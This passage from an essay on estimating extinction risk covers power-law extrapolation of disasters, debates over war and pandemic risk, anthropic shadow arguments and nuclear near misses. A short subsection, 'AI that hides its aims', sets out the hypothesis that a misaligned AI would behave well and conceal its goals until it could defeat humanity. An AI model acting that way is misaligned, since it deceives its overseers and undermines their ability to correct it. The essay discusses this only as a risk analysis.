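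That calculation slightly overstates the case against the line, because wars between states, famines among farmers and plagues in crowded cities hardly existed for most of those years. Over 5,000 years of recorded history, the line predicts only one extinction, with about a 37 percent chance of none. For these newer causes, the better reason to expect the line to bend is that epidemics have fewer people left to infect as they spread, and armies stop fighting long before every civilian is dead.

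A bend makes Tobias's objection stronger. If frequency falls faster than size rises near the top of the scale, a cause with a 3 percent chance of extinction should have produced, for every extinction, even more than ten disasters that each kill 10 percent of humanity. Anyone who defends the 3 percent has to argue that the cause is new, or that its larger disasters are hardly rarer than its smaller ones.

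### How far to trust the exponents

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) collected published exponents for many kinds of disaster. For deaths, the exponents were about 1.4 for tornadoes and terrorist attacks, 1.35 for floods, 0.58 for hurricanes, 0.41 for wars and earthquakes, and 0.26 for outbreaks of measles and whooping cough. Events ten times as deadly are 25 times rarer if the exponent is 1.4, but only 2.6 times rarer if it is 0.41.

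Researchers can also get very different exponents from the same data. Roberts and Turcotte fitted a power law to a list of 118 wars between 1816 and 1980 and found an exponent of about 0.4. The physicist Mark Newman used the same list and found about 0.8. They used different statistical methods, and probably also different thresholds for how large a war must be for the power law to hold. The table gives the number of smaller disasters that each exponent implies for a cause with a 3 percent chance per century of killing everyone. The last column assumes that the cause has been active for 80 years.

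| Exponent | Events per century killing at least 10% | At least 1% | At least 0.1% | Chance of 80 years with none above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Steinhardt's pattern) | 0.3 | 3 | 30 | Under 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.8 (Newman's fit for wars) | 0.19 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 (Roberts and Turcotte's fit) | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 68% |
| 0 (kills everyone or almost nobody) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 98% |

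Under Newman's exponent, 80 years without a smaller disaster would nearly refute the 3 percent figure, but under the other fit to the same wars, they would be only weak evidence against it. The exponent also affects whether a smaller disaster is likely to come before extinction. If it is 1, the first event to kill at least a tenth of humanity has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If it is 0.4, the chance is 40 percent, so people could not rely on a smaller disaster coming first as a warning.

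Even a well-measured exponent may not hold outside the range of the data. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years and found a clear power law with an exponent of 1.4. When they fitted shorter periods separately, the exponent varied between about 0.75 and 1.75. If the overall power law held for attacks of any size, the chance of a terrorist attack killing everyone in the next 50 years would be about 3 in a billion. That figure is close to worthless as a forecast, because such an attack would have to be more than a million times as deadly as the attacks of 11 September 2001, the worst in the data, and would need weapons that no terrorist in the data had.

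Many natural processes follow a power law up to a certain size, above which events are rarer than the law predicts. Corral and González tested several kinds and found that earthquakes in California and meteors exploding in the atmosphere followed a power law up to the largest events in the data. The largest rainfalls and tropical cyclones were rarer than a power law predicts, and a different curve described wildfires better. Physical limits explain some of this, since the amount of forest limits the size of a fire. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky reported a similar shortage of very large wars, and suggested that governments cannot manage so many fronts and allies at once, or face growing pressure at home to stop.

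Some large events are more common than a power law fitted to smaller events would predict. Statisticians call them dragon kings, and they usually arise from a mechanism absent from the smaller ones. Annual war deaths, as a share of humanity, seem to fit this pattern over part of their range. Years in which wars killed between about 0.01 and 0.1 percent of people are more common than the milder years would suggest, although the very worst years are rarer than a power law predicts. A new technology could produce a dragon king for pandemics or war, and data from before the technology existed would not show it.

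Asteroids are the best case for extrapolation. The energy of impacts follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.8 over many orders of magnitude, with one slight dip. An asteroid ten times as wide has about 1,000 times the energy, so such impacts should be about 250 times rarer (1,000^0.8), which matches the ratio between Ord's two classes. Astronomers can also check the frequency of the largest impacts directly, because large craters last and telescopes can find large asteroids, but nobody has comparable data for wars or disease.

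### Most expected deaths may come from the largest disasters

Hanson concluded from the low exponents that the largest disasters account for most expected deaths, which runs against common sense. Wars that kill a million people are rarer than wars that kill a thousand, but each one adds a thousand times as many deaths. If the exponent is exactly 1, the two effects cancel, and every doubling in size contributes the same number of expected deaths. Below 1, larger events contribute more. With the exponent of 0.41 for wars, each doubling in size contributes about 50 percent more expected deaths than the last. If that pattern held up to the whole of humanity, someone who cares about small wars should care much more about wars larger than anyone has ever seen, because about 90 percent of all expected war deaths would come from wars that kill at least a tenth of the people alive.

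Hanson warns that this holds only if the power law continues to very large events. For earthquakes, which have the same exponent, it surely does not, because no fault is long enough to shake a large share of humanity. The power law for wars also fits the record of the largest wars badly. His figures imply a war that kills a tenth of humanity about every 390 years. Steinhardt's shorter list covers about 2,250 years and includes no such war, which would have a chance of about 0.3 percent if the implied rate were right. One estimate does put the deaths from Genghis Khan's conquests at 9.5 percent of humanity, but the conquests took too long to qualify for the list.

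An estimate of extinction risk also depends on an assumption about the last survivors. Hanson first supposed that people hardly differ in their ability to withstand a disaster, so one strong enough to kill the average person would kill nearly everyone. Under that assumption, extending the war line gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a war that destroys humanity, or about 10 percent a century.

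He then supposed that people vary widely in their vulnerability, because some live in remote places, have stocks of food or are unusually healthy. If S is the number of deaths that the power law would give and T is the total population, the actual number of deaths D follows from 1/D = 1/S + 1/T. Half of humanity dies when S equals T, and nine tenths die when S is nine times T. Under this assumption, killing the last few people takes a far stronger event, and the yearly chance of extinction falls below 1 in 3 million. He put the chance of leaving fewer than a hundred people, his rough minimum for a recovery, at about 1 in 500,000.

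The two versions give similar results for every war on record, but their estimates of the chance that everyone dies differ more than 3,000-fold. More data on past wars would not show which version is right, but evidence about refuges, food stocks and isolated communities might. Tobias began to offer such evidence with his remark about villages and submarines.

### The dispute over extinction-level war

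Stephen Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1 percent. He used a power law from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which gives any war a 3 in 10,000 chance of growing to kill 8 billion people in battle. Wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths have broken out about once every two years, so there should be around 39 more by 2100, and 39 × 0.0003 is about 1 percent.

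Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90 percent of people were dead. In response, Clare and Martin (2022) examined the assumptions more closely in *How bad could a war get?* All seven studies they found had concluded that a power law plausibly describes war deaths, but only two had checked whether other curves fit as well, and both found some that did. Clare and Martin then asked whether weapons limit how many people a war could kill. They thought nineteenth-century armies could not have killed everyone, but saw no such limit for a war with nuclear or biological weapons or military AI. Clare later wrote in *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights* that nobody knows how bad a modern war could get.

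In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo (2024) estimated a risk more than a billion times lower. He fitted 111 types of curve to the years in which war killed the largest share of humanity. The 100 that fitted best gave a median extinction risk of 6 × 10^(−14) a year, or one extinction in about 15 trillion years.

Little of this disagreement comes from the data. When Grilo used only a power law, he got 0.0122 percent a year, almost the same as the 0.0124 percent that corresponds to Clare's estimate. The difference comes from the other curves, most of which fall so fast that extinction is practically impossible, and from how he combined the results. If Grilo had taken the mean of his 100 results instead of the median, he would have got 0.13 percent a year, or about 12 percent a century. That is 20 billion times his figure and about ten times Clare's.

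Ryan Greenblatt argued in the comments for something close to the mean. He reasoned that someone unsure which curve is right should weight each one by how much they believe it, and that even a small belief in a curve with a heavy tail then outweighs near-certainty in the others. A 1 percent belief in a curve that gives a 1 percent risk adds 0.01 percent to the total, whatever the other curves predict. Grilo replied that a mean lets a few badly chosen curves dominate. In his own data, adding the 34th curve to the first 33 raised the mean from about 10^(−13) to 6 × 10^(−6). He also calculated that, under the power law, a year of war that kills a tenth of humanity has about a 15 percent chance of killing everyone, which he thought far too high. Clare found 15 percent high but not ludicrous, and conceded that his own estimate might be about ten times too high.

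Greenblatt's argument about method is stronger. Taking the median discards the heavy-tailed curves, which are the ones that matter for extinction. But the curves do not deserve equal weight either, and the 12 percent figure depends on a few with little support beyond a decent fit. Greenblatt also pointed out that Grilo's method, applied to 200 years of asteroid deaths, would make an impact that kills a billion people look practically impossible, although astronomers know that such impacts happen. Grilo answered that about 0.3 percent of humanity died in the worst year of the war data, so he had to extrapolate by a factor of only about 300, compared with at least ten million for asteroids. That distinction is fair, but it does not justify a waiting time a thousand times the age of the universe.

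Clare and Grilo also disagreed about whether past wars resemble future ones. Clare noted that about a third of the wars in the data began before 1900, when a war across several continents with modern weapons was impossible. Grilo replied that destructive power has not grown steadily, because the area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89 percent since 1962.

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over the next century, a tenth of Clare's figure for war in general. Even if Clare cut his estimate by a factor of ten, the two would roughly agree, so extending the record of smaller wars upward gives no clear reason to think Ord's figure for war is too high. The objection is stronger where an estimate is high and there are few or no smaller disasters to extrapolate from, as with engineered pandemics and AI.

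### Which causes should have smaller versions?

Disasters that grow in steps, and may stop at any step, come in many sizes. Hanson notes that large wars and plagues often begin as small ones that go wrong. A new virus may infect one village, a region or the world, depending on how it spreads and what people do. So the frequency of small natural pandemics and conventional wars is good evidence about the frequency of large ones, and a high extinction estimate would imply far more large disasters than the record shows. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from natural pandemics is low, at 1 in 10,000 over the century.

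It is less clear whether smaller disasters would accompany the risk of nuclear war. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were disasters of this kind, but no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a small nuclear exchange might quickly escalate to a full-scale war. Even so, few forecasters expect such a war to kill everyone. Clare and Martin cite Metaculus forecasts for a war with at least 1,000 nuclear detonations. Users gave a 45 percent chance that it would kill more than 4 billion people, which Clare and Martin thought too high. On a similar question, users gave only a 2 percent chance of extinction.

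Some feared physics accidents, such as an experiment igniting the atmosphere, creating a black hole or changing the structure of empty space, should have no smaller versions. Each would either destroy everything or not happen at all, so a lack of smaller accidents is almost no evidence against them. Physicists have to judge the risk from theory, and Aird's impression was that researchers consider it far lower than the risk from AI or germs. These accidents can therefore hardly account for much of a 5 percent total.

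#### Engineered pandemics

An engineered germ would still spread from person to person like a natural one, and it could not be relied on to reach the last survivors. Most people able to make one would lack the skill or the wish to perfect it, so accidents and clumsy attacks should outnumber successful attempts at extinction. Aird thought such a germ was much more likely to kill a very large number of people, and perhaps cause a collapse, than to kill everyone directly. But a group that wanted everyone dead could aim for that from the start. If only a few groups ever have the means, their intentions matter more than any pattern in past outbreaks.

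Metaculus users gave a 10 percent chance that a biological catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity will kill 95 percent. If every pandemic that kills 95 percent is an existential catastrophe, and no milder one is, Ord's 1 in 30 implies about a 1 in 3 chance over the century of an engineered pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity. That is nearly twice the chance that the historical record gives for all causes together. Someone who accepts Ord's figure should either accept this one too or explain why engineered pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity would so rarely kill fewer than 95 percent.

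The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* that Ord gives too little support for his risk estimates for either natural or engineered pandemics. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones, so nearly all of it depends on the danger that engineering will add, and past outbreaks provide little evidence about that.

The reply about timing works as a defence of Ord's figure for now, but it may not hold for long. Suppose the tools become widespread and carry a 3 percent risk of extinction over 50 years. With an exponent of 1, we would expect about 30 engineered pandemics that kill at least 0.1 percent of humanity over those 50 years, or three every five years. The chance of going five years without one would be only 5 percent. With an exponent of 0.4, we would expect about one such pandemic in a century, so we would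 learn very little by waiting.

#### AI that hides its aims

The case for sudden catastrophe from AI goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If an AI system had aims that conflicted with ours and understood its situation well enough, it would gain nothing from attacking while people could still defeat it. We should therefore expect such a system to behave well and cause no small disasters until it could win. The commenter who wrote about "mini-versions" still thought this account was closest to the truth.

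Aird was less sure. Developers might improve AI gradually and deploy many systems of similar strength, and some of these would probably act too early, hide their aims badly or fail partway. People could also use AI to kill on a large scale without any system seeking power for itself. He thought such disasters might be much more likely to kill 5 to 25 percent of people than to kill everyone. He also pointed out that nobody has clear evidence that AI could cause such a sudden jump, and that people should consider this before rejecting a hypothesis because it predicts no jump.

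An expert can hold both views in part. Suppose someone puts the existential risk from AI at 5 percent, half of it from systems that hide until they can win and half from failures that smaller disasters would almost certainly precede. If AI systems become very powerful and the smaller disasters never come, that person should drop the second half, which would lower the estimate to about 2.6 percent. A longer absence of disasters would barely reduce it further. To go lower, the expert would need evidence about the systems that hide, such as a reliable way to find out a system's goals.

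## Does our own survival hide the evidence?

The argument from survival relies on humanity having survived every year so far. A common reply is that this record proves nothing, because nobody could have observed anything else. If people had died out in 1962, no one would be alive to examine the record, so everyone who does examine it finds no human extinction, however large the danger was. This bias, which arises because only survivors can look at the record, is called an observation selection effect.

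*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* gives a typical version of the reply, which its author, Jessica Taylor, rejects. In this version, nuclear war could have wiped out humanity in the 1960s in 99 percent of possible worlds, and everyone alive today would still have been born in one of the others.

If the reply is sound, the 80 years since 1945 without a civilisation-scale disaster are not evidence against even a risk of 5 percent a year, which they would otherwise nearly rule out. The reply matters much less for a risk of 5 percent a century, because those years are only weak evidence against it to begin with.

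### A toy model of the effect

The astronomer Milan Ćirković put the reply in mathematical form in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). He considers one very destructive event, such as a giant volcanic eruption, that may have happened in some past period. P is the chance that it happened, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does.

There are three possible histories. Either there was no eruption (probability 1 − P), there was one and people survived it (probability PQ), or there was one and it killed everyone (probability P(1 − Q)). Only the first two leave anyone to look back, so the chance that an observer finds an eruption in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

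Ćirković's example sets the chance of an eruption at P = 0.5 and the chance that people survive one at Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have no eruption. Of the 500 that do, only 50 still have people. People therefore find an eruption in their past on 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or about 9 percent. The true chance was 50 percent, which is 5.5 times as high.

The gap grows without limit as Q approaches 0, because an event that kills everyone leaves nobody to observe it in the historical record. The gap disappears as Q approaches 1.

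Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow*, where "anthropic" refers to the existence of observers. They argued that people who estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars from past frequencies will systematically underestimate the risk of events that leave no observers. *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* adds that the more recent the period, the smaller the largest disaster we could find in it. Life could have recovered from an enormous impact a billion years ago, but not from one last week. If all the greatest disasters on record are very old, the risk may therefore appear to have fallen even if it has stayed constant.

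### Evidence from outside the shadow

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for evidence that such a bias could not affect. They accepted that survival proves little. In their view, even nearly 4 billion years of life on Earth does not rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years and that Earth has been extremely lucky.

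One way to avoid this survival bias is to look at other planets, whose destruction would probably have left us alive. We know that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, because the black hole's gravity would still disturb the orbits of the other planets. This method fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. Nobody could see it destroy another planet before it reached Earth.

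For that case they used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, it would have destroyed most regions of space before then, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They multiplied the rate at which habitable planets formed at each time t by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. If τ were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. They concluded that natural events of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. They did not apply this limit to nuclear weapons or engineered germs.

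The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the inference fails. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed early and one that formed late have the same chance of lasting until observers evolve, so the rate cannot be inferred from the formation date. The factor e^(−t/τ) makes sense only if the danger could also prevent a planet from forming, which an asteroid strike on an existing planet could not do.

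Kent is right about asteroids, exploding stars and most of the other dangers that Tegmark and Bostrom list. But they needed the argument most for vacuum decay, which would prevent later planets from forming. Their limit seems to hold for vacuum decay but not as a general rule.

### What the Moon's survival shows about colliders

Tegmark and Bostrom also used their limit to argue that particle accelerators are safe, and Kent disputed that too. He had already examined this kind of reasoning in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched until it had consumed the Earth. A group of physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years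 without destroying it.

On cautious assumptions, the group's first report could only show that the risk from ten years of experiments was below about 1 in 10,000, yet it called this a comfortable margin of error. In a 2015 note, Kent guessed that the mistake came from how unlikely the Moon's survival would be if a catastrophe at the collider were almost certain. In that case, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon over its lifetime, and its chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000). But the exponent shrinks in proportion to the risk at the collider, so the Moon's survival is much weaker evidence against a small risk. The table applies his reasoning to several levels of risk.

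| Risk from the collider | Dangerous strangelets expected on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe and even a risk of 1 in 1,000, but it is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000, which would still be terrible. Another group put the upper limit at 2 in 100 million. Kent calculated that a risk at that limit would still mean an average of 120 deaths, given the 6 billion people then alive.

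He also stressed that an upper limit on a risk is not an estimate of it. The Moon would still be there if the true risk were zero, as current theory suggests. Similarly, 80 years without a catastrophe do not rule out a risk of 5 percent a century, but they give no reason to believe the risk is that high.

None of this involves a selection effect, because the record would be too short to exclude a small risk even for an observer who was never in danger.

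### The case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, where any eruption may end all life, and Jill, who lives on Mars and faces no such danger. Both know how often eruptions have happened on Earth and that none ended all life. Only Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But they have the same facts about the Earth's history, so Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate of the risk. The long survival of life on Earth is clearly evidence about that risk for Jill, so on his argument it is evidence for Jack too.

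Thomas accepts Ćirković's formula but not the conclusion. If Jack knew that the chance of an eruption was 1 in 2 per period, he should expect to find eruptions in only about 1 in 11 past periods. But Jack knows the frequency and wants to work out the chance. Suppose he finds exactly one eruption in 11 periods, and each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. The table compares two possible values for the chance of an eruption.

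| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower chance |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher chance |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower chance |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, we would expect a record with so few eruptions if the true chance were much higher. But survival itself is strong evidence for a lower chance, and when Jack takes both into account, the deadliness of the eruptions cancels out. His odds are 72 to 1, the same as for someone who gets one head in 11 coin tosses and wonders how the coin is biased. Thomas thinks defenders of the shadow looked only at the second row.

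He also answers an analogy that makes the shadow seem obvious. If a net has holes six inches wide, catching no small fish does not show that the pond has none. But if someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the wide holes are themselves evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, Jack's existence so late in the Earth's history is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

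If Thomas is right, the limit on natural extinction risk derived from humanity's 200,000 years of survival needs no correction for selection effects, and Tegmark and Bostrom didn't need their indirect method. Thomas calculates that if we count the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay in our region as evidence, the average time between such events is at least 4.5 billion years, at 95 percent confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's method gave a minimum of only 2.5 billion years at the same confidence level.

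### What a defender of the shadow has to assume

A defender of the anthropic shadow needs a reason to leave out the first row of the table. One option is to treat one's own existence as certain, so that it can never count as evidence. Toby Crisford tests this in *Against anthropic shadow* with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. Crisford thinks a player who survives pulling the trigger should be almost sure they picked the safer gun.

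Jonas Moss disagreed in the comments, arguing that the player could not have observed the other outcome. Crisford replied that someone who has learned nothing from surviving the first shot should be willing to switch guns before a second. Players who always keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive about once in 1,000 games. Moss conceded that his approach looked incoherent, but he was still uneasy about treating non-existence as something one could have observed.

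Will Howard made a similar objection in Rose's (2024) forum thread about Thomas's paper. He imagined players who draw balls from a jar and lose at the first red one. Everyone who gets far enough to make a decision has seen no red balls, so he thought they should not trust that evidence. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game and finding that ordinary updating gave the best results, because more players survive when red balls are rare.

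#### Two theories of self-locating belief

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is in the world, and there are two well-known theories of how to form them. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses that make it more likely, which favours worlds with many observers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in some group. Philosophers have not settled on either, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) still discusses both alongside other rules.

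Taylor applied both SIA and SSA to the Cold War. In her example, a cold war has either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of ending humanity, and the two are equally likely beforehand. People survive in 1 percent of the dangerous worlds and 90 percent of the safer ones, so under either assumption the survivors should give odds of 90 to 1 that they live in a safer world.

Thomas relies on neither theory. He assumes that people should normally match their beliefs to the known chances, a principle he defends in *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021). If a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, people should be 50 percent confident that it will land heads, even if the result affects how many people will ever live. Some versions of SSA conflict with this assumption, so a reader who prefers one of them could reject part of his argument.

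#### Many planets

The two theories can disagree if there are several inhabited planets. In Rose's thread, Lukas Finnveden considered two planets with the same chance of extinction after a first period, either 50 percent or 10 percent, with both values equally likely beforehand. Someone alive in the second period should put the probability of the higher risk at about 36 percent under SIA and 39 percent under SSA. With a complete shadow, it would have stayed at 50 percent. Another commenter, Trammell, attributed the small difference between SIA and SSA to the doomsday argument, a separate and disputed consequence of SSA that favours worlds where few people ever live.

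Crisford does get the complete shadow by making two assumptions. The first is that very many inhabited planets share the same unknown risk. The second is that people should treat themselves as a random pick only from observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Some observers will then reach that stage whatever the risk is, so being one of them is no evidence of how large the risk is.

The first assumption may be true, but the second looks arbitrary. "The same stage" could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet forms or 100,000 years after language appears. Bostrom himself wrote in *Anthropic Bias* that conclusions of this kind are scientifically respectable only if they do not depend much on which observers one includes. Trammell doubted that anyone had ever argued for such a narrow group, and Finnveden found no discussion of the choice in a quick search of the 2010 paper.

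The blogger Scott Alexander raised a harder question. Most planets cannot support life, and we explain our presence on one that can by pointing out that we could not have appeared elsewhere. Alexander asked why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to catastrophes. Trammell answered that our survival is evidence that this planet is safe but not that others are. This seems right, and it saves part of Ćirković's original argument, which was mainly about whether Earth's history is typical of habitable planets. The selection effect is real for that question, but an expert who puts the risk to humanity at 5 percent is making a claim about this planet.

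Some writers still defend the anthropic shadow. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks it usually makes natural catastrophes look 10 to 100 times rarer than they are, though even the higher rate would leave Earth habitable for at least millions of years. He worries more that a catastrophe may be overdue and that a small human action could trigger it. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025) extends the idea to world politics, which one commenter on the piece compared to a belief in magic. A large effect requires such specific assumptions that the shadow should probably change a risk estimate very little.

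### Disasters that leave survivors

Even if the shadow were real, it could hide only events that leave no observers. A disaster that kills 1 percent of humanity leaves 99 percent alive to record it, so Q, the chance that humanity survives, is practically 1 and Ćirković's formula gives practically no bias. If a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity also had a 10 percent chance of leading to extinction, Q would be 0.9, and survivors would underestimate the frequency of such disasters by a factor of at most 1.11.

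No engineered pandemic since 1945 has killed at least 1 percent of humanity. With an exponent of 1, a 3 percent risk of extinction per century implies an expected 2.4 such pandemics over that period. Only 0.024 of these would have killed everyone, and people would have survived to record the rest. Accounting for our own survival therefore raises the chance of seeing no such pandemics only from 9.1 to 9.3 percent.

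With an exponent of 0.4, the anthropic shadow would hide a larger share of the pandemics, but their absence was already weak evidence. The shadow could hide every case of a danger that kills either everyone or nobody, but such a danger causes no smaller disasters whose absence the shadow could explain.

Our survival could hide a smaller disaster only if that kind of disaster nearly always grew into one that killed everyone. Limited nuclear wars would be hidden only if they usually escalated until nobody was left, which forecasters think very unlikely. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with the point that survivors of a nuclear war would rebuild. In a world where such wars were likely, most people might therefore live after one and find its traces. Nuclear close calls leave even more witnesses because they killed nobody.

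So the anthropic shadow is at best a reply to the argument from our survival, and probably a weak one. It does almost nothing to answer the argument from the absence of smaller disasters.

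## Do near misses count as the missing warnings?

A near miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not. In an online debate about existential risk, a sceptic argued that if humanity had faced large dangers, people should remember many near misses, because such events leave witnesses. An opponent replied that the superpowers had nearly used nuclear weapons against each other on four publicly known occasions during the Cold War. The sceptic called this speculative and added that civilisation had survived the two bombs dropped on Japan. The opponent rejected the comparison because the Cold War arsenals were so much larger.

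The two disagreed about how likely war had been at the point when each incident ended, a probability nobody can observe directly. Near misses can stand in for the smaller disasters missing from the record if war was likely, but they were little more than false alarms if it was very unlikely.

### Four nuclear incidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Washington had told Moscow about this in advance, but nobody told the submarine's officers, who had lost radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) quotes a witness who heard the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shout that he would "blast them now". On B-59 three officers had to agree before firing, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders.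 But *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites an account in which Savitsky never came close to firing. On another submarine, the captain ordered his crew to ready torpedoes mainly because he feared that the political officer would report him for hesitating.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Staff recognised the alarm as false. The usual explanation is that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, but *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) cites evidence that test data had somehow reached the live displays.

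On 26 September 1983, sunlight triggered a false alarm of five incoming American missiles in the Soviet satellite warning system. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the warning bunker, told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he had no hard evidence and was going against standard procedure. He distrusted the system because it was only months old, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles.

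In January 1995, Russian warning crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase with the launch codes, but he did not fire. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) wrote that they knew of no other case in which an American or Russian leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a warning.

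| Incident | What failed | What held | What else had to go wrong for a nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Radio contact, and the message about practice charges | The need for three officers to agree | One torpedo had to set off a wider war |
| NORAD, 1979 | The separation of test data from live displays | Checks by staff | The president had to believe the warning and order a launch |
| Petrov, 1983 | The satellites | Petrov's judgement | His superiors and the Soviet leaders had to believe the warning |
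| Norway, 1995 | Identification of the rocket, and every check below the president | Yeltsin's decision | Nothing, apart from obedience to his order |

### From incidents to a probability

To turn such incidents into a probability, analysts borrow a method from the safety analysis of nuclear power plants. They estimate how often the first step towards an accident happens and multiply that by the chance that each remaining barrier fails. Baum and his co-authors illustrate the method with a model by the engineer Martin Hellman of a war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba:

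rate of war = I × P1 × P2 × P3

Here, I is the number of initiating events per year, and P1 is the chance that such an event becomes a full crisis. P2 is the chance that someone then uses a nuclear weapon, and P3 is the chance that this use leads to full-scale war.

Hellman counted three initiating events in about 50 years, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three became a crisis. He had no historical data on how often a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon (P2) or how often that use leads to full-scale nuclear war (P3), so he allowed 10 to 50 percent for each. The resulting risk of full-scale nuclear war is between about 0.02 percent a year (0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1) and about 0.5 percent a year (0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5). At a constant rate, that is 2 to 39 percent per century.

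If Hellman had counted six initiating events instead of three, his estimate would have been the same. The rate of initiating events would have doubled, but the share that led to a crisis would have halved, because there would still have been only one crisis. A longer list of minor scares therefore does not raise the estimate, which depends on one crisis in 50 years and two guesses. Hellman argues that even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 is useful. A risk of 1 in 100 million a year would be acceptable, whereas at 1 percent a year deterrence would probably fail within the lifetime of a child born today.

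### What the published models find

Barrett and his co-authors had better data on the early steps. They modelled inadvertent war, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counter-attack. In the American system, operators investigate a suspicious signal at a "missile display conference". If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the signal, they call a "threat assessment conference". They call a "missile attack conference" and brief the president only if the warning still looks convincing. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held 999 missile display conferences and six threat assessment conferences. It is not publicly known to have held any missile attack conferences in that period.

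A barrier's failure rate is harder to estimate if the barrier has never failed. Barrett's team started by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updated on the number of times the barrier had held. After n successes, this gives an average failure rate of 1/(n + 2). If leaders have rejected one serious false alarm, as Yeltsin did, the formula gives a 1 in 3 chance that they would launch after the next one. This figure mostly reflects how little anyone knows about such decisions, and Barrett's team warns that the method is better at giving ranges than best estimates.

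Under this formula, a near miss raises the estimated frequency of dangerous incidents but also the estimated reliability of the barrier that stopped it. Suppose that over 80 years n false alarms reached a national leader, who rejected them all. The estimated risk of war is then n/80 × 1/(n + 2) a year. That is 0.4 percent for one alarm, 1.0 percent for ten and 1.2 percent for a hundred. The estimate never exceeds one war per 80 years, which is roughly the limit that 80 years without a war would suggest anyway. To learn more, we would need separate evidence about how close the last barrier came to failing.

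How an analyst classifies a single incident can also greatly change the result. Lundgren estimated a 35 percent chance that a mishap would cause nuclear war during the 44 years of the Cold War. The Petrov incident was the only mishap in his model that he treated as one the system had mistaken for an attack, because the usual procedure would have passed the warning on as real. Removing this incident lowered the estimate to 15 percent. Removing Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet leaders may have seen as cover for an attack, lowered it only to 33 percent.

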